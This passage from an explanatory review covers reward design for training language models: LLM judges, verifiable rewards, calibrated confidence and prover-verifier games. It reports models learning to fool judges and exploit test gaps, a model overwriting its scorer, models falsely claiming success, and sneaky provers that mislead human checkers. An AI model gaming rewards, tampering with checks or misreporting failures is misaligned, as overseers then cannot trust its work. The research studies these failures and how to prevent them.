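Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge can overstate accuracy. Subtracting p, the share of correct answers, from the acceptance formula gives

A − p = (1 − p)m − pf ≤ 1 − p

The inequality holds for any judge because the miss rate m can't exceed 1 and the false rejection rate f can't be negative. The experiments show how close training comes to the limit it sets.

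| Setting | Starting accuracy | Limit | Gap after training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |

An accurate model makes few errors, so the judge can overstate its accuracy only slightly, even if the judge is bad at catching errors. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, though this figure comes from a single run.

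The limits in the table are based on accuracy before training, so they apply only if accuracy does not fall. In one of Wang's experiments, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost every answer. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached about 98 points, well above the limit of 67 calculated from starting accuracy.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers produced after training. This share fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before any comparison and accept the candidate answer only if the two matched. The candidate was visible throughout. The judge could therefore catch these errors, but seeing a candidate had apparently made it more likely to agree.

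To accept a wrong answer under this rule, the judge must independently make the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore cannot exceed its error rate on the questions the model got wrong, which Zhou puts at about 7%. Zhou then repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

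The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the same model with its reasoning off answered only about a fifth of them correctly. This favors the remedy, because the judge could effectively write its own answer key. When Zhou used judges to pick the best of 16 computer programs, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice.

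*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy on four small programming tasks. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 batches of eight programs, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next batch. Half of a program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then used hidden tests to identify which high-scoring programs were wrong.

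One task was to merge overlapping or touching number ranges. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. These programs typically merged 1–2 with 3–4, which was wrong. The judge found the line that caused this error and praised it. When the judge had to answer first, no such programs remained in either run.

In the second task, converting written durations into numbers, the remedy increased the number of wrong programs with high scores, from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so programs with the same fault matched it. One run recovered almost completely. The other ended with programs that averaged a score of 0.99 but passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own solution. The two remaining tasks were too easy to show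 any effect.

Gozel suggests checking in advance whether the judge can solve the task itself, a check that cost only pennies. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which is consistent with the failure on that task. But it solved the range task in only one of three attempts, so the remedy's success there may be partly due to luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, solved the range task every time, and even as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 of 96 such programs.

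### A worked example of a shared mistake

Suppose an answer-first judge grades 100 questions. It solves 90 correctly, but a misconception leads it to a tempting wrong answer on each of the other 10. Before training, the model answers any question correctly 70% of the time, gives the tempting wrong answer 20% of the time and gives some other wrong answer 10% of the time. The judge accepts 63 answers on the first group of questions (70% of 90) and 2 on the second (20% of 10). If training then maximizes acceptance, the model always gives the judge's answer.

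| Per 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 90 |
| Accepted answers | 65 | 100 |
| Undetected errors | 2 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 7% | 100% |

The model has improved a great deal overall. But on the 10 difficult questions, its accuracy has fallen from 70% to zero, and the judge now misses every error the model makes.

The limit on the miss rate doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how often the judge errs on questions the model gets wrong. That rate rises from 10% before training to 100% afterward, when the only errors left are the ones the judge shares. Zhou's 7% may therefore not hold over much longer training.

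A judge that makes scattered mistakes is less harmful, because the correct answer can still earn the highest average reward.

### Judge quality and the gap between judge and model

Wang asked whether a judge's own quality or its lead over the trained model matters more. The experiments tested 12 pairs, each made up of a judge and a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, again on GSM8K. The judges stayed fixed and did not answer the questions themselves before grading. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

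The table shows five pairings with the smaller model. The AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | Miss rate, before → late in training | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
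| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges were fooled less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of the deception was −0.69, with a margin of error from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between depth and the gap between judge and model was only −0.30, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap also did not predict how quickly the judges were fooled. The 0.5-billion model with the 3-billion judge had a larger gap than the 1.5-billion model with the 7-billion judge, yet it fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner.

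This evidence favors judge quality, but not conclusively. Wang calculates the gap partly from the judge's AUC, so the two measures overlap, and 12 pairings are too few to separate them. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model, and the smaller judge solved problems about as well as the model did. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when a model is clearly more capable than its judge.

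Even the best judge accepted simple mistakes. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82. No pairing of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than four points. Training on the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could have improved more than it did with the judges. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even when trained on the answer key.

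### A judge that matched the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor obtained a much better result. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a 27-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answers. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers averaged the estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect," then adjusted them using 1,024 labeled answers from other models, so that a score of 0.8 would mean roughly an 80% chance of being correct.

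After 100 training steps, accuracy on 500 test problems had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge's average score stayed four to six points below the model's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the model had learned to fool the judge.

| | Zhou | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade-school math | Grade-school math | Competition math |
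| Trained model | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B, working step by step |
| Starting accuracy | 21% | 33% and 61% | 72% |
| Judge | The same model | Separate, 0.6B to 8B | Separate, 27B |
| Answers scored in training | About 1,000 | 9,600 to 16,000 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy after training | Unchanged | Little changed or lower | 4.65 points higher |

Judge quality most likely explains the difference. The 27-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.956 on the model's own answers during training, compared with 0.885 for Wang's best judge before training. Wang's results also suggest that better judges are harder to fool.

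Calibrated scores, which Agnihotri and Kapoor emphasize, probably matter less. Wang also calibrated the judges' scores, and the models still fooled the judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested an ordinary judge, with less accurate probabilities, built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. It raised accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 76.8% for the calibrated judge, a difference that chance could explain.

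High starting accuracy probably helped, since it left fewer errors to disguise, but it can't be the whole explanation. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the model for 50 steps on problems where only 17% of its answers were correct. The judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28, but its miss rate stayed at 9–10%. Accuracy on the test problems rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, a difference that chance could explain.

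The number of scored answers doesn't explain the contrast either, since Zhou's model learned to fool its judge after about 1,000. Still, 100 steps may be too few to expose the weaknesses of a strong judge. With Wang's best judge, the smaller model typically needed about 190 steps before the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. Unlike Wang, Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a mild penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior.

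The favorable result comes from a single run with one small model, and FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, conducted the study. The result may not extend to other subjects. When the judge gave an answer a probability above 0.9, the answer was correct 87% of the time in math, but 74% of the time in programming and 76% in graduate-level science. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the lower accuracy to limits on what the judge can detect, since a model that reads a program without running it may miss the unusual input that makes the program fail.

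## Rewards computed from correctness

A judge that only reads a program may overlook the unusual input that makes it fail, but a computer can run the program on that input and compare the result with the correct one. When a task has an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker, developers can compute the reward from such a check instead of asking a judge for an opinion. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi note in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, that it underlies most open reasoning models.

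### How a verifiable reward works

A typical round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. A program, the checker, compares each final answer with the key, runs the code on the tests or checks the proof. An answer that passes earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.
3. The training procedure computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
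4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one of about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

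When the reward is computed from correctness, the judge's taste doesn't affect it. A clumsy correct solution gets the same reward as an elegant one, and confident prose doesn't raise the reward for a wrong answer. So the model can't raise the miss rate by writing more persuasively, but it can still do so by finding gaps in the check.

### Errors that checkers make

Checkers that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. A program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, rule-based checkers reject 7–14% of correct answers on average, while at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers.

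Tests for computer code tend to err toward accepting wrong programs, because a program only has to work on the inputs that someone thought to test. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Some setups also let the model tamper with the checker. When one small model could overwrite the program that scored it, the hacking rate reached 99.9% and the model solved only 1.2% of its tasks.

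Random errors do less harm than one might expect from these figures. Correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones as long as the reward for correctness, 1 − f − m, is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers the reward for correctness to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76% without flips. Other models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped.

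### What models learn from incomplete tests

Real checkers make systematic errors. A test suite that misses a bug misses it every time, so the same wrong program earns a reward whenever the model writes it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training. Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short programming tasks in two versions that differed only in their tests. One version used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

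The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks scored with the larger set of tests, the model trained on that set was only 0.20 points ahead of the model trained on the original tests, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points. Both models outperformed the untrained one.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% contained real bugs, rather than failing because of quirks in the additional tests. Their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of incorrect programs. The incomplete tests therefore rewarded errors without teaching the model to make more of them. Two other small models gave similar results. The study doesn't show what would happen with larger models, longer programs or much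 longer training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to a perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting certain correct answers had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections.

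Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage to accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly," accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the trigger was "python," accuracy fell to 0.6%. Models that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic and mostly got it right. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run, then gave an arbitrary number. The checker's miss rate at the start of training did not predict these results, because a rare trigger can become common once training rewards it.

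Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason for such disagreements. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. If that wrong answer is 77 for every question, each question reinforces it. If it is 77 only for 6 × 8, training on the other 63 questions discourages 77, and this carries over to 6 × 8 because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

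Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the checker accepted. When each error worked on a single question, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When one error worked on all 64 questions, the share averaged 16%, and the true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The share varied widely across the ten runs, with one ending at 56% and five ending below the starting level. With larger training steps, however, the shared error grew in all ten runs.

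This could explain the contrast between the other two experiments. The word "python" worked on every sum, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's study were specific to their tasks. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and a model with about 100,000 parameters is weak evidence about commercial systems. Still, two repairs to the checker removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Developers should therefore first fix the errors that the model repeats across questions.

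Other recent results also suggest that the dangerous checkers are those that accept too much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a 2026 experiment that trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every output. In every replication run, training with one over-accepting checker led to a lower true reward than training with the exact one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the use of a language model to check medical answers against written criteria. With a weak checker, the rate of incorrect credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, across three model sizes.

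### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer does not depend on how the model reached it. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 13/32 into 1/2. Grading with an answer key would give the first solution full reward and reinforce the faulty method along with the answer.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to reward more than final answers. The other is that many mathematical tasks ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. The paper reports that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and also approved proofs with obvious flaws.

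Their remedy was to train a language model, the verifier, to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's problems and then give a score, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians'. It could therefore still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing problems. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real. The quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

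The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to grade its own proof, and when the output had the required format, its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A flawed proof receives no reward if the model presents it as perfect, and 0.24 if the model includes an honest and well-argued admission of the flaw. A correct proof that the model recognizes as correct receives 1. The model therefore gets more reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it.

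The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs, so these results do not depend on the verifier's approval alone. But the verifier can still miss errors. In the last two rounds of its training, a proof counted as correct if repeated automatic checks found no genuine error, so a proof with an error that the models consistently missed would have been labeled correct in the training data.

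### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers offer a stronger guarantee. In Lean, for example, people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. Style, reputation and plausibility don't affect the result, and a proof with a missing step fails.

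This guarantee covers only the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi emphasize, and that statement may not express the intended problem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a claim about every natural number n greater than 0 but types "n < 0" by mistake. No natural number is below zero, so the statement is true whatever the claim is, and Lean will accept a very short proof that is valid but doesn't establish the intended claim.

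Definitions can cause subtler problems. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0. A reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would misunderstand what the proof shows.

A person must therefore still read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands. A system in training could exploit flawed statements. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that no one could prove. The auditors confirmed 398 of the findings by machine. Automatically translating answers into formal language adds further errors. When one system did this before proving the answers, 84.5% of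 those it accepted were correct.

### Rewards that make guessing costly

An ordinary verifiable reward gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know," so a guess can only help, even if it has a 1% chance of being right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), among others, on this point. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer.

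If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 10 it needs a 91% chance of being right, and with λ = 100 a 99% chance. Setting λ to 0 restores the ordinary reward, under which the model should always guess.

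Telling an already trained model about the penalty had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues let 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, either answer or abstain, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was as high as 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 10% error rate and a 100-point penalty, answering everything earns about −9 points per question, while abstaining on everything earns 0.

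On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small model trained without the penalty (λ = 0) gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, the error rate fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. At λ = 20, the penalty was so high that the model abstained on everything.

The table shows the results on difficult competition mathematics with a larger model, per 100 answers. The last two columns follow from the others.

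| Penalty λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 prevented about five wrong answers and lost only one correct one. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 prevented another 3.5 wrong answers but lost almost 25 correct ones, which is worthwhile only where errors are very harmful. A developer must choose the penalty before training, and a single model given the penalty in its instructions adjusted only weakly to it.

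### Rewards for honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state how sure it is, so that each user can decide what level of confidence is enough. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness. The second, known as the Brier score, penalizes the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

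p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%.

Both terms are necessary, because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Even with both terms, replacing the Brier score with the common logarithmic penalty would make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right was below about 65%. An obviously wrong answer with zero confidence would still earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn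 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

Damani and colleagues compared their method, RLCR, with ordinary verifiable rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the ordinary reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer and was right 63% of the time would have a gap of 0.37.

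The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the ordinary reward, and 0.40 for the untrained model. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A separate program trained to predict the ordinary model's errors came close to RLCR on the original questions, with a gap of 0.07, and did slightly worse than RLCR on the others, with a gap of 0.24.

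Some questions have several reasonable answers, such as the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the method to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. On a set of medical cases, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than repeated single answers did. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a model trained to give only one diagnosis.

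Penalties and confidence rewards both depend on the checker. If it randomly rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being correct passes with probability 0.3 + 0.6p. With a penalty of λ = 1, the model then gains from answering whenever p is above 33%, instead of the 50% threshold under a perfect checker. Under the confidence reward, the model does best by stating 66% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct, because the answer has a 66% chance of passing. If the model finds a wrong answer that always passes, it will learn to give that answer with full confidence.

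### Multiplying and adding rewards

Developers sometimes want to reward evidence as well as correctness, for instance by checking whether retrieved documents support an answer. But support doesn't guarantee correctness. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. The document seems to support the answer that the book was written in 1949, but it was written in 1948.

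In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), Ji, Kwak and colleagues combine correctness and support from evidence by multiplication. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s range from −1 (the evidence contradicts the answer) to 1 (the evidence fully supports it).

| Answer | Multiplied: c × (1 + s) | Added: c + s |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 2 | 2 |
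| Correct, with no clear evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but fully supported | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, with no clear evidence | 0 | 0 |

If the reward adds the scores for correctness and support, a wrong answer with good support gets as much reward as a correct answer without it. A model that has trouble with the medical facts could therefore get reward by repeating whatever the documents say. If the reward multiplies the two scores, support adds nothing to the reward unless the answer is correct.

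Adding a reward for support to one for correctness can still be appropriate when training a judge. Ma and colleagues reward a model for judging whether a sentence is correct and, at half the weight, for judging whether the documents support it. The model earns the second reward for recognizing support rather than for producing a supported answer.

The reward that Ji and colleagues actually used protects less well than the table suggests, because their correctness score is not simply 0 or 1. Exact agreement with a reference answer makes up 58% of the score, shared words 25% and length 17%. A completely wrong answer of at least 80 characters therefore scores 0.17, and full support doubles this to 0.33. Long medical answers rarely match a reference word for word. An answer without an exact match but with a word overlap of 0.2, about the average in their tests, scores about 0.22, and three-quarters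 of that comes from length.

The model also found ways to score well with the support checker, GPT-4o-mini, without giving better answers. First, its answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters on average, since a short answer makes fewer claims that evidence could contradict. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it replied in one sentence that this may not happen but that the user should avoid eating them, and the checker rated this answer as fully supported.

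When the researchers penalized very short answers, the model stopped searching for documents in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching restored the searches but shortened the answers again. After the researchers limited the number of steps per question, 64% of the answers were in Chinese, apparently because the English-language checker found fewer contradictions in them. Instructing the model to answer in English ended this.

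Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker with a moderate approval rate trains better models than one that approves readily. The sequence of shortcuts is informative, but the evidence for this conclusion is thin. Similarity to physicians' answers was 0.600 with a moderate checker and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, from one training run each. A third checker, which labeled nearly every claim neutral and so gave almost no guidance, reached 0.599.

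### Whether models admit failure

During training, a checker identifies the failures. Users usually have no checker, so they depend partly on whether the model admits that it failed. Ordinary verifiable rewards don't favor admitting a failure over hiding it, because both earn 0.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used a number puzzle to study the effects of rewarding correctness. The model must combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can combine 2, 3, 5 and 8 to reach 31 with 8 × 3 + 5 + 2. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report its failed attempts, then trained it 20 times with a reward only for solving the puzzle.

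The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzles (34–49%) but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Ten admitted more failures than the starting model and ten admitted fewer, so training did not consistently make the models less open. When they didn't admit a failure, they either ended without comment or claimed success. They falsely claimed success after 9–28% of failures, and the range was 2–59% in 19 runs with a larger model.

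Tiny differences changed the outcome. In one test, the researchers varied only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, and the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point with different random choices, and the rate ended anywhere between 11% and 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

The instability extends beyond admissions. The researchers also taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to do so, and after training the phrase appeared in between none and 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Behavior therefore tends to survive when the training specifies it clearly, but can drift otherwise.

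Developers can reward admissions directly, as Shao and colleagues do in their proof-writing system, but a reward cannot reinforce an admission that the model no longer produces. Feng and colleagues tried a more general remedy, a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts. For the small model, the penalty roughly halved the spread in admission rates but somewhat reduced the number of puzzles solved. For the larger model, it cut the spread by about two-thirds and reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures. Smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi model families did not show the same large spread, so developers would need to measure it for their own models over several training runs.

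## Rewards that help the judge find errors

Many tasks have no answer key, test suite or proof checker, so a person or a model still has to judge the output. Developers can try to make errors easier for that judge to see, so that the miss rate m falls without the false rejection rate f rising. Telling the same judge to be stricter cannot lower m without raising f.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large language model, the prover, to write math solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier in their main experiment had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that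 the verifier accepts. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions, sorted with an answer key, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover receives other problems, each with a role chosen at random, and writes several solutions to each.
3. The verifier scores these solutions, and a program compares their final answers with the key. Both results determine the prover's reward.
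4. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models start every round from their original state, so only the verifier's training data changes. The table shows the reward that worked best. V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
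|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | +V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, above-average score | −V′ | +V′ |
| Any solution with a below-average score | −1 | −1 |

This reward penalizes the helpful prover for a wrong solution that the verifier finds very convincing, which an ordinary judge-based reward does not do. The prover also loses reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds unconvincing, which pushes down the rate at which the verifier rejects correct solutions. The verifier's own training lowers the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

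In theory, the game can reach a point where every helpful solution is correct and accepted (p = 1 and f = 0) and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted (m = 0). Kirchner and colleagues prove this for provers that could produce any solution and a verifier that chooses its strategy first. The guarantee doesn't extend to real neural networks or to people, who may misjudge even a prescribed check, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

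### Effects on people with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. They also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

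The checkers saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so their overall error rate e is the average of f and m, and the reward for correctness, 1 − f − m, equals 1 − 2e. If e doubled from 15% to 30%, that reward would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. Training on correctness alone can therefore make a model more accurate and its remaining errors harder to catch, even though it doesn't use a judge's approval.

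People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as training progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written math. Its accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. No person took part in the training, so the improvement in people's judgments depends on people and the small verifier having trouble with similar things.

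That similarity also has a downside. In a pilot study, people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, as the flaws became subtler. The evidence is weak because only ten people took part, and fatigue could explain the decline, since they saw the rounds in order over a month. But if the effect is real, the procedure also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

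The relative size of the two models matters. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They don't rule out that better settings would have helped.

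### The need for known answers

Both models need an answer key in training, so the game does not replace ground truth. A developer who has a key could reward correct answers directly. The game is useful if a model trained this way also writes checkable solutions for tasks without a key. Kirchner and colleagues used only grade-school math and did not test this.

The key also limits which errors the game can correct. A wrong solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes an example labeled incorrect in the next only if its final answer disagrees with the key. If faulty reasoning leads to the right answer, or the key is wrong, the verifier learns to accept the error. People may also miss errors that the verifier catches, and the game does not correct those mistakes.

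The legibility tax is the accuracy a model gives up for clarity. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points in the original experiment, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. Kim and Lee propose splitting the work between a solver, trained only for correctness, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check without changing the answer. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A model trained with their version of the original game scored 22.3%.

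Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which were about 43% of all answers here, so the user still depends on the verifier to reject them. A clear explanation added afterward may not describe how the solver reached its answer.

### Debate over a text the judge cannot read

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue before a judge. Each defends a different answer, and the model whose answer the judge picks is rewarded, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. If false answers are harder to defend than true ones, these objections will lower m. But a skilled debater may also talk the judge out of a correct answer, which raises f.

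Many early tests used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and hid the passage from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue about such a passage. With debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had only the question. Training or selecting the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate.

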